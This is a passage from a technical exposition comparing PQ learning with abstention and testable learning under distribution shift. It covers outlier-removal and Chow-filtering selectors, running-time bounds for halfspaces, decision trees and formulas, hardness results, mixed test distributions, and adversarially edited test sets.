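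The method can still reject harmless points. In one dimension, it keeps all points from a Gaussian with half the standard deviation of P. But in 1,000 dimensions, the square of the polynomial Σᵢ(xᵢ² − 1)/√2000 averages about 281 under that narrower Gaussian, and with k = 2 and α = 1, the algorithm would reject nearly all the points. The PQ definition allows this because the two distributions barely overlap in so many dimensions.

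### Halfspaces of large bias in both models

When nearly all training labels agree, the TDS learner from the previous section predicts the common label everywhere, after using moments to rule out much test weight beyond the unknown hyperplane. The PQ learner of Goel and colleagues makes the same prediction but replaces the moment test with outlier removal. It uses k of order log(1/ε) and α = ε/2, which keeps the rejection rate on P below ε. The first guarantee covers the polynomial (w·x)^k for every direction w, including the unknown one. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a point from Q is accepted and lies beyond distance τ is at most

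(400/ε) · (2k − 1)!!/τ^(2k),

where (2k − 1)!! = 1·3·5·…·(2k − 1) is the average of (w·x)^(2k) under the Gaussian.

With ε = 1% and τ = 6, the TDS learner needs matching moments only up to degree 4, since 3/6⁴ is 0.23%. The PQ learner needs polynomials of degree 10, which give a bound of 0.72% despite the extra factor of 40,000. In 100 dimensions, there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4, while a polynomial of degree 10 has about 47 trillion coefficients.

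At these constants, no degree is enough for a hyperplane closer than about 5.6. The learner would then have to estimate the halfspace from its labels, and at a distance of 5.6 the factor e^(τ²) from the previous section is about 4 × 10¹³.

The extra factor matters little asymptotically. If τ² is a large enough multiple of k, the second fraction shrinks exponentially as k grows, so degree O(log(1/ε)) still suffices. The PQ learner therefore runs in time d^(O(log 1/ε)), like the TDS learner. Before this result, every PQ learner for halfspaces under a Gaussian took time exponential in some power of d.

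### Intersections, decision trees and formulas

The same selector turns L2-sandwiching polynomials into a PQ learner. For an allowed rejection rate η, Goel and colleagues run outlier removal with α = η/2 and fit a polynomial to the training labels by least squares. If the sandwiching precision σ is a small constant times εη, the transfer argument with C = 400/η gives an error of O(λ/η) + ε on accepted points. The TDS learner only needs precision of order ε. How much the extra factor of η matters depends on how fast the polynomial degree grows as σ shrinks.

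This matters little for decision trees. A *decision tree* of size s reads one input bit at a time, and each of its s leaves gives a label. If P is uniform over bit strings, stopping the tree at depth D gives two polynomials that sandwich it. The lower polynomial is −1 on every input still undecided at that depth, and the upper one is +1. Both have degree at most D, because whether an input follows a given path depends on at most D bits. At most s nodes lie at depth D, and a random input reaches each with probability 2^(−D). The gap between the polynomials is 2 on the undecided inputs and 0 on all others, so the average squared gap is at most 4s/2^D.

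For s = 100 and σ = 1%, a degree of 16 is enough. For σ = 0.01%, which equals εη when ε = η = 1%, the degree rises only to 22.

Halfspaces require a higher degree. Klivans and colleagues extended constructions from pseudorandomness research to show that, for Gaussian inputs and uniform bit strings, an intersection of r halfspaces has a sandwiching degree of Õ(r⁶/σ²), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. Going from σ = ε to σ = ε² changes the 1/ε² in the exponent to 1/ε⁴. For one halfspace and ε = 1%, the degree rises from the order of 10,000 to the order of 100 million, and both are too large to use.

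*Formulas* combine bits with "and", "or" and "not". Their known L2-sandwiching degree depends mainly on the size s, and for depth t it is √s · O(log(s/σ))^(5t/2). A DNF formula has depth 2, so the running time for a formula with d terms on d bits is more than d^√d. Linial, Mansour and Nisan had proved in 1993 that ordinary PAC learning of DNF formulas under the uniform distribution takes only quasipolynomial time, meaning that the exponent is a power of a logarithm. The exponent in the PQ bound for this class was therefore exponentially larger.

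### Iterative Chow Filtering

Chandrasekaran and colleagues removed most of this gap by replacing L2-sandwiching with *L1-sandwiching*, which requires the average of p_up − p_down to be small, but not the average of its square. If the difference is 1,000 on a fraction 0.00001 of P and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.01, while the average of its square is 10. Braverman had proved that the L1-sandwiching degree of a constant-depth circuit is only a power of log s. Circuits include formulas and can also use one gate's output several times.

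The new transfer lemma avoids squares by using the hypothesis f̂ that the learner has already trained. Let labels now be 0 and 1. Where f̂ = 1, the only possible mistake is f = 0, and where f̂ = 0, it is f = 1. We can therefore write the error as a sum and bound each part with the sandwich:

f̂·(1 − f) + (1 − f̂)·f ≤ f̂·(1 − p_down) + (1 − f̂)·p_up.

The right-hand side exceeds the left by at most p_up − p_down. The average of the right-hand side under P is therefore at most the probability that f̂ and f disagree, plus the sandwiching precision σ. Suppose each of its two terms averages at most R times as much over accepted test points as under P. Then the error on accepted points is at most R times the disagreement under P, plus Rσ.

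Each term averages a polynomial over only the region where f̂ takes a particular value. Averages of a function multiplied by a monomial are called *Chow parameters*, after C. K. Chow, who used them in 1961 to characterise threshold functions. Chandrasekaran, Klivans, Kontonis, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan had already used L1-sandwiching in 2024 to build TDS learners that compare the Chow parameters of f̂ on the test set with those under P.

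A selector can't generally make these parameters match. Suppose that P is uniform on [−1, 1], Q is uniform on [0, 1], and f̂(x) is 1 for x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. A selector that rejects little of P has to accept nearly all of [0, 1]. The average of f̂ is then about 1 on accepted test points and 1/2 under P. The new lemma allows for this because it needs only an upper bound, and R = 2 is enough here.

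*Iterative Chow Filtering* enforces these upper bounds. After a preliminary cut that removes extreme points, it proceeds as follows, counting a polynomial as zero outside the region under consideration:

1. For each of the regions f̂ = 1 and f̂ = 0, consider the polynomials p of bounded variance whose average absolute value is at most about ε/R under P. Find the region and polynomial with the largest average of p over the remaining test points.
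2. If this average is at most ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest threshold t for which points in the region with |p(x)| > t make up a share of the test sample at least R times their share of the sample from P, plus a small amount Δ. Reject these points and return to step 1.

The first step is a convex optimisation problem. The same integral argument as before shows that the threshold exists. Every round removes at least a fraction Δ of the test sample, so there are at most 1/Δ rounds.

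Each round rejects a fraction of the test sample that is at least R times the fraction of P it rejects. No test point is rejected in more than one round, so the test sample fractions add up to at most 1, and the total rejection rate on P is at most about 1/R.

Earlier filters, including spectral outlier removal and a method that Klivans, Stavropoulos, Tian and Vasilyan developed for contaminated training data, compare only the inputs and ignore f̂.

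To get a PQ learner, Chandrasekaran and colleagues set R to about 1/η. They train f̂ by fitting a polynomial that minimises the average absolute error on the training labels. Let f* be the function in the class with the smallest combined error λ, and split λ into its training part λ_train and its test part λ_test. Let opt be the lowest training error of any function in the class. The error on accepted points is then at most

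λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/η + ε.

If λ_test, λ_train and opt are each 0.1% and η = 5%, the new bound is 4.1% plus ε. The earlier bound has the same form up to constants, but its proof multiplies errors by at least 400/η, which is 8,000 here, so it is vacuous unless λ is below about 0.0125%. The constants in that proof are loose, but the new bound is the first that is informative at such noise levels, and it also applies to ordinary halfspaces.

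The method requires P to be *hypercontractive*, meaning that the high moments of a polynomial under P are not too large compared with its average absolute value. Gaussians, all log-concave distributions and the uniform distribution on bit strings are hypercontractive. Unlike the earlier method, this one doesn't need a bound on the coefficients of the sandwiching polynomials. This matters for functions of several halfspaces under log-concave distributions, because the known polynomials for that class come without such a bound.

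### Running times and error guarantees

The table gives running times for an error of ε, with a rejection rate of η = ε for PQ learning. "Noisy" means labels may be arbitrary, and ε is then the error added to the terms in the last row. A *polynomial threshold function* labels a point by the sign of a polynomial, so a halfspace is the degree-1 case.

| Class | P | PQ, earlier methods | PQ, Chow filtering | TDS |
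|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous halfspaces, noiseless | Gaussian | poly(d, 1/ε) | slower | poly(d, 1/ε) |
| Homogeneous halfspaces, noisy | Gaussian | d^Õ(1/ε⁴) | d^Õ(1/ε⁴) | poly(d, 1/ε) |
| All halfspaces, noiseless | Gaussian | d^O(log 1/ε) | slower | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| All halfspaces, noisy | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^Õ(1/ε⁴) | d^Õ(1/ε⁴) | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of r halfspaces, noisy | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^Õ(r⁶/ε⁴) | d^Õ(r⁶/ε⁴) | d^Õ(r⁶/ε²) |
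| Decision trees of size s, noisy | uniform bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) | no faster | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Formulas of size s and depth t, noisy | uniform bits | d^(√s · O(log(s/ε))^(5t/2)) | d^(O(log s)^O(t) · log(1/ε)) | d^(O(log s)^O(t) · log(1/ε)) |
| Threshold functions of degree 2 | uniform bits | 2^O(d) | d^Õ(1/ε¹⁸) | d^Õ(1/ε⁹) |
| Threshold functions of any fixed degree | Gaussian | 2^poly(d) | poly(d) for fixed ε | poly(d) for fixed ε |
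| Functions of a fixed number of halfspaces | log-concave, mean zero, identity covariance | none | poly(d) for fixed ε | poly(d) for fixed ε |
| Error with noisy labels | | O(λ/η) + ε | λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/η + ε | O(λ) + ε; λ + opt + ε with L1-sandwiching |

For PQ learning, Chow filtering improves the running times in the rows for formulas and threshold functions, and it gives the first bound for functions of several halfspaces under log-concave distributions. For DNF formulas and constant ε, the time is d^(O(log² s)), which essentially matches ordinary PAC learning. This doesn't conflict with the hardness of PQ learning conjunctions, because the hardness argument assumes a learner that works for every P, while here P is uniform. For noisy halfspaces and their intersections, only the error bound improves. For noiseless halfspaces, using the disagreement region still works better, combined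 with spectral outlier removal when the bias is large.

For TDS learning, the 2024 work on L1-sandwiching had already given the better exponents. Chow filtering adds *tolerance*, meaning that the learner must also accept when Q is only close to P. Goel and colleagues had given tolerant learners for the classes with L2-sandwiching polynomials, and Chow filtering extends this to all the classes in the table with L1-sandwiching polynomials. Tolerance matters for test sets in which only some points are out of distribution.

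The filter also explains why the TDS exponents are different. A tolerant TDS learner uses the selector only to measure what fraction of the test set looks wrong, and it rejects the whole set if that fraction is too large. Unlike a PQ learner, it doesn't have to keep the rejection rate on P below η when Q is far from P, so it can choose R close to 1 instead of 1/η. Errors under P then grow very little on the accepted points, so a sandwiching precision of order ε is enough.

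Some exponents in the table may be out of date, because *Sandwiching polynomials for geometric concepts with low intrinsic dimension* (2026) proves L2-sandwiching bounds for more classes and distributions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether efficient PQ learning requires sandwiching polynomials. The homogeneous halfspaces in the first row are learnable without them, since the learner can locate the hyperplane directly.

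## Is one model ever easier when the training distribution is fixed?

Without label noise, counting how often the selector abstains on held-out test points turns a PQ learner for a fixed distribution P into a TDS learner for the same P. PQ learning can therefore be easier only in that it doesn't need those extra test points. Whether TDS learning can be much easier than PQ learning is a harder question. The 2026 equivalence rules this out for learners that work for every P, but its proof does not cover learners that work only for a specific distribution, such as a Gaussian.

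### A Gaussian cut in half

The proof sends points through a grid of tests and runs the TDS learner at each node on the part of P that arrives there. Suppose P is the standard Gaussian on a line, and exactly the positive points reach some node. The training distribution at that node then has mean √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and variance 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36.

A TDS learner for Gaussian data may begin by checking that the test points have mean 0 and variance 1. At this node, where the training data comes from half a Gaussian, it rejects almost every time, even if the points from P and Q that arrive there have the same distribution. The reduction needs to turn a rejection into a test that distinguishes single points from P and Q, but this learner rejects samples from both, so its rejections don't help distinguish them. The node can't become a leaf either, because the learner almost never accepts. Another Gaussian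 learner might accept here, but its soundness guarantee doesn't cover this training data.

Restricting P to a region preserves boundedness and margins, so the proof still works under those assumptions, as Klivans and colleagues note. But it does not preserve the mean, the covariance or the independence of coordinates. Restricting P to a convex region, such as a half-line, also preserves log-concavity, but the regions in the grid need not be convex. Halfspaces remain hard to TDS learn for arbitrary P on a bounded domain with a small margin, and the efficient algorithms use the shape of the Gaussian, which restriction does not preserve.

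### Keeping the rest of P in place

For some TDS learners, one can adapt the proof to keep the training distribution fixed. At a node N that a point from P reaches with probability p, one builds each test point by drawing a point from P and, if it reaches N, replacing it with a point from Q that also reaches N. In the example, the resulting test set has the usual left half of a Gaussian, with Q's points on the right. One then runs the learner on the original P and this test distribution, Q*, with accuracy pε.

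- If P and Q look the same at N, then Q* = P and the learner must accept.
- If the learner accepts, its error on Q* is at most pε. Points at N make up a fraction p of Q*, so the error on Q at N is at most ε.
- If the learner rejects too often, the hybrid argument gives a test on one point that separates P from Q* with advantage c/m, where m is the number of test points and c is a constant. Since P and Q* differ only at N, the test's advantage there is larger, c/(mp).

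Suppose the learner needs at most B/ε test points for accuracy ε. At accuracy pε it needs at most B/(pε), and the advantage at N is at least cε/B, however rarely points reach N. The number of grid levels needed is then polynomial in B and 1/ε, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. So a TDS learner for one fixed P gives a PQ learner for that P if the TDS learner's test sample size grows no faster than 1/ε.

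If the test sample grows as 1/ε² instead, the guaranteed advantage is only cpε²/B, which shrinks at nodes that few points reach. A smaller advantage requires more levels, which create nodes that even fewer points reach, so the argument no longer works.

### Classes that are hard in both models

Some classes are hard for TDS learning even when P is fixed and computation is unlimited. Klivans and colleagues proved this for monotone functions under uniformly random bit strings and for convex sets under a Gaussian. When ε and δ are at most 0.1 and d is large enough, a TDS learner for either class needs at least 2^(0.04d) training examples or at least 2^(0.04d) test points.

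For monotone functions, the proof hides the shift by making the test distribution Q uniform on a random set S of M d-bit strings. Let f(x) = 1 exactly when x has a 1 everywhere that some single string in S does, so every test point has label 1. A random training string meets this condition for a given random string with probability (3/4)^d, because each bit violates it only when the given string has a 1 and the training string has a 0. The probability that any of N training examples has label 1 is therefore at most MN(3/4)^d. The N test points look like fresh random strings unless one of them repeats, which has probability at most N²/M.

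With M = 2^(0.1d) and N = 2^(0.04d), both probabilities go to 0 as d grows. The learner then gets the same kind of data as when f is constantly 0 and Q = P. In that case it must accept at least 90% of the points and label them 0, which is the wrong label here.

The exponent 0.04 could be raised to anything below about 0.138, because the argument works whenever some M is much larger than N² and much smaller than (4/3)^d/N. In 100 dimensions, 2^(0.04d) is only 16, but the argument with M = 50 million rules out a learner with 3,000 training examples and 3,000 test points.

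The proof for convex sets has the same structure. The convex set is the hull of a ball that contains less than 1% of the Gaussian and a set of hidden Gaussian points just outside the ball. Each hidden point adds a thin spike to the hull, and Q is supported on the tips of these spikes. Random points in high dimensions are so far apart that probably no training point falls in a spike, so nearly all training labels are 0. With the constants in the proof, the argument works only above several hundred thousand dimensions, although sharper estimates of the distance between Gaussian points would lower that figure considerably.

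These bounds apply to PQ learning too, since the reduction from PQ to TDS learning doesn't change P. This also follows directly, because a PQ learner has to accept nearly all fresh training inputs and can't tell them from the strings in S that it hasn't seen. It could abstain on every test string it has seen and still reject almost nothing under P, but those strings are a negligible part of S.

Monotone functions and convex sets separate both PQ learning and testable learning with distribution shift from agnostic learning, but not from each other. With P fixed, agnostic learning is the easiest of the three for these classes, taking time 2^(√d) at constant accuracy, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The order is different for arbitrary P, where an agnostic learner always gives a PQ learner. That conversion changes the training distribution, so it fails when the agnostic learner works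 only for one P.

The ordering is reversed for noiseless halfspaces under a Gaussian. PQ and TDS learners both take time d^(O(log 1/ε)), while agnostic learning with statistical queries takes d^(Ω(1/ε²)). So with P fixed, neither PQ nor TDS learning is always easier or always harder than agnostic learning.

### Intersections of halfspaces

The largest difference between published running times concerns intersections of r homogeneous halfspaces under a Gaussian. The PQ learners based on sandwiching polynomials take time d^Õ(r⁶/ε⁴). For noiseless data in which each label has probability at least ε, Klivans and colleagues gave a TDS learner that takes time

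(dr/ε)^O(r) + d·(r/ε)^O(r²).

For two halfspaces and ε = 10%, the exponent of d falls from the order of 640,000 to a small constant. Their TDS learner works as follows:

1. Use the training labels to find an r-dimensional subspace that nearly contains the normal vector of every halfspace.
2. Choose a fine grid of directions u in this subspace. Reject the test set if its variance in any direction is at least 2, or if too many test points lie in a narrow slab |u·x| ≤ s for any u in the grid.
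3. List all intersections of r halfspaces with normals in the grid that have low training error. Reject the test set if any two of them disagree on more than ε/2 of it. Otherwise accept and output any function on the list.

One function on the list has normals close to the true ones. The checks in step 2 ensure that nearby halfspaces rarely disagree on the test set, so this function has low test error. The learner doesn't identify this function, but after step 3 all the others nearly agree with it.

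No proof shows that PQ learning must be slower here. In fact, each check has a version that rejects single points, and together these give a PQ learner of comparable speed:

- **Variance.** Spectral outlier removal with polynomials of degree 1 keeps the average of (v·x)² over accepted test points to order 1/ε for every unit vector v, while rejecting a small fraction of P. This is weaker than a variance below 2, but a finer grid makes up for it.
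- **Slabs.** Whenever a slab holds more than ε/r of the test sample, abstain on that slab. This happens at most r/ε times, since each removal uses up that much of the sample. A slab has Gaussian weight at most 0.8s, so with s = ε²/(4r) all the removals together reject at most 0.2ε of P.
- **Disagreements.** Fix one function h from the list. Whenever another function on the list disagrees with h on more than ε of the test sample that is left, abstain where they disagree. This happens at most 1/ε times. If every function on the list has training error at most ε²/8, any two disagree on at most ε²/4 of P, so these removals reject at most ε/4 of P.

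On accepted points, the function with nearly correct normals then differs from the truth on at most about 2ε of Q's mass, and h differs from that function on at most ε. The selector has at most (r + 1)/ε rules besides the outlier removal, so polynomially many samples are enough for its guarantees to extend to new points. For any fixed r, the running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε, as it is for the TDS learner. The published exponents therefore differ because of which algorithms people have written down.

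The condition that both labels are reasonably common matters in both models. Without it, Klivans and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time statistical query algorithm can TDS learn intersections of homogeneous halfspaces, even of just two. Two nearly opposite halfspaces intersect in a thin wedge that contains almost none of the Gaussian's mass, so the training labels are all 0. But Q may put noticeable probability on an unknown hyperplane inside the wedge.

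Balanced labels are not enough for halfspaces with offsets. One halfspace can split the data evenly while the other lies far from the origin in an unknown direction. The training labels then give information only about the first halfspace, and Q may have much of its weight beyond the second. For two such halfspaces, the exponent of d must grow almost as fast as log(1/ε). Since P stays Gaussian, all these lower bounds also hold for PQ learning.

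### A proved gap in the number of labels

Differences in sample size are easier to prove. Let v be the VC dimension of the class. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes PQ learning needs on the order of v/ε² labelled examples. TDS learning without noise needs only about v/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

In the earlier example, P gives each of 100 rare points a probability of 0.01%, Q is uniform on them, and at most one has label 1. About 37 are still unseen after 10,000 labelled examples. With ε = 0.3%, a PQ learner may reject at most 30 rare points, so it must accept at least seven unseen ones. If the point with label 1 is chosen at random from the 100, it is among those seven with probability about 7%, and the error on Q is then 1%, which exceeds ε. A PQ learner with δ = 5% therefore needs more than 10,000 labels.

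A TDS learner needs no labels in this example. It can predict 0 everywhere and accept if no rare point makes up more than 0.2% of a large test sample. When Q = P, each rare point makes up about 0.01%, so the learner accepts. When Q is uniform on the rare points, each makes up 1%, so the learner rejects.

For a general class, a TDS learner can stop Rejectron after its first search. The learner rejects the test set if the function found disagrees with h on more than ε/2 of the test points, and otherwise accepts. The search includes the true function, so acceptance limits the error of h. If Q = P, about v/ε training examples ensure that every function that fits them is within ε/4 of h, so the learner accepts.

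As with noisy halfspaces, TDS learning is easier here because a TDS learner can check each possible function separately, while a PQ learner has to handle all of them at once.

This gap remains when P is fixed and known, but it is only a factor of about 1/ε, and the equivalence theorem ignores polynomial factors. The search may also be intractable. For homogeneous halfspaces under a Gaussian, a TDS learner can replace the search with the efficient moment-based test used for noisy labels. In 100 dimensions with ε = 1%, this reduces the label count from roughly 250,000 to roughly 10,000, ignoring constants. But the test needs on the order of d⁴/ε² unlabelled points, far more than counting points in the disagreement region requires.

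### A proved gap with noisy labels

With arbitrary labels, the models differ in the error they can guarantee. Klivans and colleagues show that, if running time doesn't matter, a TDS learner for any class of finite VC dimension can achieve error 2λ + ε on the test sets it accepts. The learner accepts a test set only if every pair of functions in the class disagrees about equally often on training and test inputs. Their efficient learners based on moment matching guarantee 32λ + ε.

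The square-root limit, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues also point to, prevents a PQ learner from keeping both its error on Q and its rejection rate on P to order λ. A small example shows that fixing P doesn't remove this limit. Let P be uniform on [0, 1], and let the class contain the functions that are 1 on one interval and 0 elsewhere. All training labels are 0. Q is uniform on [0, 0.01], which is divided into 100 intervals of length 0.0001. The test labels are 1 on one of these intervals, chosen at random, and 0 on the rest. The function that is 1 only on the chosen interval makes no test errors and is wrong on 0.01% of the training data, so λ = 0.01%.

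The learner cannot find the interval. If it accepts half of the stretch and labels it 0, it rejects 0.5% of P, and its average error on Q is 0.5%. Accepting more raises the error and lowers the rejection rate by the same amount, so their sum is always at least 1%, which is √λ. A TDS learner avoids the problem by rejecting this test set.

The loss also appears when one builds a TDS learner by counting a PQ learner's abstentions. The error bound includes both the PQ learner's error and its rejection rate, so it is of order √λ at best, while a TDS learner designed directly can achieve order λ. With noise, PQ learning therefore implies only a weaker form of TDS learning.

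TDS learners for regression with neural networks appeared in 2025, but the same comparison doesn't carry over to regression. In the counting argument, each rejected point adds at most one error. With squared loss, predictions off by 100 on 1% of the points add 100 to the average loss. Unless the outputs are bounded, a guarantee on accepted points therefore gives little control over the average loss of a predictor that has to answer everywhere. Even the easy direction, from PQ to TDS learning, would need a new definition or an extra assumption.

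### What a separating class would need

A stronger separation would require a class that, without noise and for one fixed P, has a polynomial-time TDS learner but no polynomial-time PQ learner. None of the results above gives such a class, but they narrow the search for one.

If the VC dimension is polynomial in d, Rejectron PQ learns the class from polynomially many examples, so any separation would have to be purely computational. ERM would have to be intractable on Rejectron's artificially relabelled data. If the functions have short descriptions and are quick to evaluate, P = NP would make ERM efficient, so an unconditional separation would prove P ≠ NP. A realistic result would rely on a cryptographic assumption or apply only to a restricted kind of algorithm, such as statistical query algorithms.

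The class also couldn't have low-degree L1-sandwiching polynomials under a hypercontractive P, because Iterative Chow Filtering would then learn it. Its TDS learner would need a test sample whose size grows faster than 1/ε, since otherwise the grid argument with Q* would give a PQ learner. This excludes most tests that count points in suspicious regions, because about 1/ε points are enough to tell whether a region's probability is well below or well above ε.

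Tests that compare averages are better candidates for a separation. Estimating an average to within ε generally takes on the order of 1/ε² points, and a mismatch doesn't identify which points caused it. However, filters that remove single points can replace the moment tests for halfspaces, decision trees and formulas. A separation would need a test of averages that no such filter can replace.

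## What happens when only some test points are out of distribution?

The choice between rejecting points and rejecting whole test sets matters most when the test data are mostly ordinary. A clinic may see the same kinds of patients as before, plus a few from a region missing from its training data. We can write such a test distribution as a mixture,

Q = (1 − a)·P + a·R,

where R is any other distribution and a is the share of test points that come from it. Call a point *familiar* if it comes from P and *foreign* if it comes from R. One function f in the class still labels everything. The learner knows neither a nor R, and nothing marks the foreign points.

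### What a PQ learner guarantees on 10,000 points

The PQ guarantee holds for every Q, so it covers mixtures. On average, the selector abstains on at most a fraction ε of the familiar points, whatever a and R are. The limit on errors covers both kinds of point together:

(1 − a)·err(P) + a·err(R) ≤ ε,

where err(·) is the probability that the selector accepts a random point from the given distribution and h mislabels it.

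Take 10,000 fresh test points with a = 5% and ε = 1%, so about 9,500 are familiar and 500 foreign. If the learner succeeds, then on average

- it abstains on at most 95 familiar points;
- it accepts and mislabels at most 100 points of either kind;
- it accepts at least 9,405 points, so at most 1.06% of the labels it gives are wrong.

Chance moves the first two counts by about 10 in either direction.

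All 100 errors may fall on foreign points, so that the learner mislabels 20% of them and either labels each of the other 400 correctly or abstains. If the selector accepts exactly 100 foreign points, all 100 labels may be wrong. If a is no larger than ε, the guarantee allows errors on every foreign point. To keep errors below 1% of the foreign points when a = 5%, the learner must run with ε = 0.05%. Rejectron's data requirement grows as 1/ε², so this takes roughly 400 times as much data.

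The 95 familiar points lost to abstention may also be similar to each other. If patients with a rare condition make up 0.9% of P, the selector may abstain on all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning where abstaining unevenly would itself cause harm, and recommend collecting more diverse training data instead.

The abstention rate gives a lower bound on a. If a selector abstains on a fraction r of Q, then a ≥ (r − ε)/(1 − ε), so 400 abstentions in 10,000 suggest that at least 3% of the points are foreign. The rate gives no matching upper bound, since the selector may accept foreign points.

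### The same points in the TDS model

A TDS learner may reject all 10,000 points, because completeness applies only to test sets drawn from P itself, and in some cases it must reject them. In the threshold example, let P be uniform on [0, 1] and R uniform on (1, 2], with every training label 0. As before, θ = 1 and θ = 3 both fit the training data, but any hypothesis's errors under the two now add up to at least a = 5%, so one of them is at least 2.5%. With ε = 1%, the learner must therefore reject the test set with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The user then gets no labels for the 9,500 points from P, which the learner could have labelled easily.

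A PQ learner has the same uncertainty about (1, 2] but can limit its abstentions to that interval. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, it accepts no more than 200 of the 500 foreign points on average, because otherwise it would make more than 100 errors under one of the two thresholds.

The user of a TDS learner can avoid the rejection by tolerating more errors. Goel and colleagues show how to choose how large a shift the reduction from PQ to TDS learning accepts. Suppose the PQ learner has error at most γ and rejection rate at most η. If the reduction rejects only when the abstention rate exceeds η + t plus a sampling allowance, it accepts every Q within total variation distance t of P, and the final error is at most γ + η + t plus a similar allowance. With γ = η = 1% and t = 5%, it accepts the 10,000 points, but up to about 7% of the labels, or 700, may be wrong. The PQ learner's limit is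 100, and the user doesn't know where the extra errors are.

### How many foreign points a whole-set test accepts

The original reduction of Klivans and colleagues uses PQ accuracy ε/4 and a cut-off of ε/3, which for ε = 1% is 33 abstentions in 10,000. On a mixture, the selector's abstention rate satisfies

rej(Q) ≤ (1 − a)·ε/4 + a.

This stays below ε/3 as long as a ≤ (ε/12)/(1 − ε/4), or about 0.08%. The reduction is therefore sure to accept the test set only if at most about eight points in 10,000 are foreign. Above that level, whether it accepts depends on how many foreign points the selector accepts. In the threshold example with a = 5%, the selector abstains on at least 450 points on average, so the reduction rejects the set.

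Eight is the limit for a very large held-out sample, where chance has no effect. With 10,000 held-out points, a selector that uses its full allowance abstains on 25 points on average when Q = P, and on more than 33 about 5% of the time. If it also abstains on eight foreign points, the reduction rejects the set nearly half the time.

Other choices of the PQ accuracy γ and the cut-off c let the reduction accept test sets with a larger share of out-of-distribution points. It accepts a share of up to a = (c − γ)/(1 − γ), with an error of at most c + γ. Similarly, the test for homogeneous halfspaces that counts points in the disagreement region can accept a share of about ε/4, because the region has weight at most ε/2 under P and the cut-off is 3ε/4. The table ignores sampling error.

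| Whole-set test with ε = 1% | Foreign share it always accepts | In 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Moment test up to degree 4 | below 0.01% | 0 |
| Reduction, original settings | 0.08% | 8 |
| Halfspace test based on the disagreement region | 0.25% | 25 |
| Reduction with γ = 0.1% and c = 0.9% | 0.80% | 80 |
| Upper limit for any TDS learner for thresholds | 2% | 200 |

The last row comes from the threshold example. The two errors there add up to at least a, so at least one of them exceeds ε when a > 2ε.

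Moment tests do worst because one distant point can change an average a lot. The version that Klivans and colleagues analyse rejects if any moment is off by more than ε/(100·B²·d^(4k)), where k is the degree of the polynomials and B bounds their coefficients. For d = 10, k = 2, B = 1 and ε = 1%, this tolerance is 10⁻¹². A test with a much looser tolerance can still reject because of one point. Among 10,000 Gaussian points, the average of x₁⁴ is about 3, and chance moves it by about 0.1. Replacing one of them with an out-of-distribution point at x₁ = 20 raises the average to about 19, so a test that allows only for chance variation rejects the other 9,999 points too.

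The position of the foreign points matters as much as their number. Fifty foreign points with x₁ = 2 and otherwise Gaussian coordinates raise the average of x₁⁴ by only 0.065, which is within chance variation. In a test that counts abstentions, each foreign point adds at most one to the count, however distant it is. TDS learners designed to accept small shifts, such as those based on outlier removal, also avoid the problem with distant points.

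### Foreign points that resemble the training data

Some foreign points may look just like familiar ones, and a PQ learner can't reject those freely. By the density-ratio bound from the first section, the selector rejects at most a fraction κ·rej(P) of all foreign points in regions where R is at most κ times as dense as P. With κ = 10 and ε = 1%, the learner rejects at most 50 of the 500 foreign points in such regions, in addition to the 95 familiar ones.

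Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the bound with mushrooms. Suppose the training images show 100 species and the test images show nine of those species and one new one, with the species equally common within each set. The total variation distance is 0.91, so the general bound allows the learner to reject nearly everything. But each of the nine known species is only ten times as common in the test data as in training, so with ε = 0.1%, rejected images of known species make up at most 1% of the test data. Even if the selector rejects every image of the new species, it rejects at most 11% of the test data in total.

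If the learner knew both densities, it could abstain exactly where Q(x) > P(x)/ε. This rule rejects less than a fraction ε of P, and the error on Q is at most 1/ε times the error of h on P. In the example with a = 5% and ε = 1%, the learner would abstain only where R is more than about 2,000 times as dense as P. To guarantee an error of at most 1% on Q, h would need an error of at most 0.01% on P.

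Learning the densities well enough is generally impossible. Goldwasser and colleagues note that even distinguishing P = Q from the case where P and Q do not overlap can take on the order of √N examples on a domain of N points. For strings of 100 bits, that is about 10¹⁵ examples. Rejectron avoids this by looking only for differences that matter to some function in the class.

### When nearly every point is foreign

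As the first section noted, a PQ learner that accepts very few test points may mislabel all of them. With a = 99% and ε = 1%, this could happen to the 100 or so familiar points if the learner rejected every foreign one. On a mixture, the error rate among accepted points is at most

ε / [(1 − a)(1 − ε)],

which is 10% for a = 90%, 51% for a = 98%, and no limit at all for a = 99%.

The equal-mixture trick, which adds points from P to the unlabelled data, also limits the error on P. It would leave at most one of the 100 familiar points mislabelled on average. Rejectron doesn't need the trick for this, because its hypothesis fits the training data and so is accurate on P if the sample is large enough.

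Even then, the learner may accept 100 foreign points and mislabel them all, so about half of its labels may be wrong. Reducing ε to 0.05% lowers the maximum share of wrong labels to 5%.

### An adversary who edits the test set

The 10,000 points in the example had to be fresh because the PQ definition limits only probabilities under P and Q. If P is continuous, a selector could abstain on every test point it saw in training without changing its rejection rate on P. Rejectron's guarantee against an adversary does cover the test points that the learner sees. The adversary knows the n training examples, n test points drawn from P (the *true* test points), h and the learner's code, and may replace any number of the test points. The learner then sees the edited set and chooses its selector.

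Let v be the VC dimension of the class, and let

ε* = √((2v/n)·log₂(2n)) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron run with this ε* makes at most ε*·n errors on the edited set and abstains on at most ε*·n of the true test points. If the adversary replaces 500 points, Rejectron therefore abstains on at most 500 + ε*·n points in the edited set. This bound uses the number of replaced points where the bound for mixtures uses total variation distance.

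For thresholds on a line, v = 1. With n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, ε* is 5.4%, which allows 539 errors and 539 lost true points. Lowering ε* to 1% takes about 390,000 training points and as many test points. The guarantee also holds when the adversary adds correctly labeled training examples, as long as Rejectron's weight on disagreements with training points exceeds the new total number of training examples.

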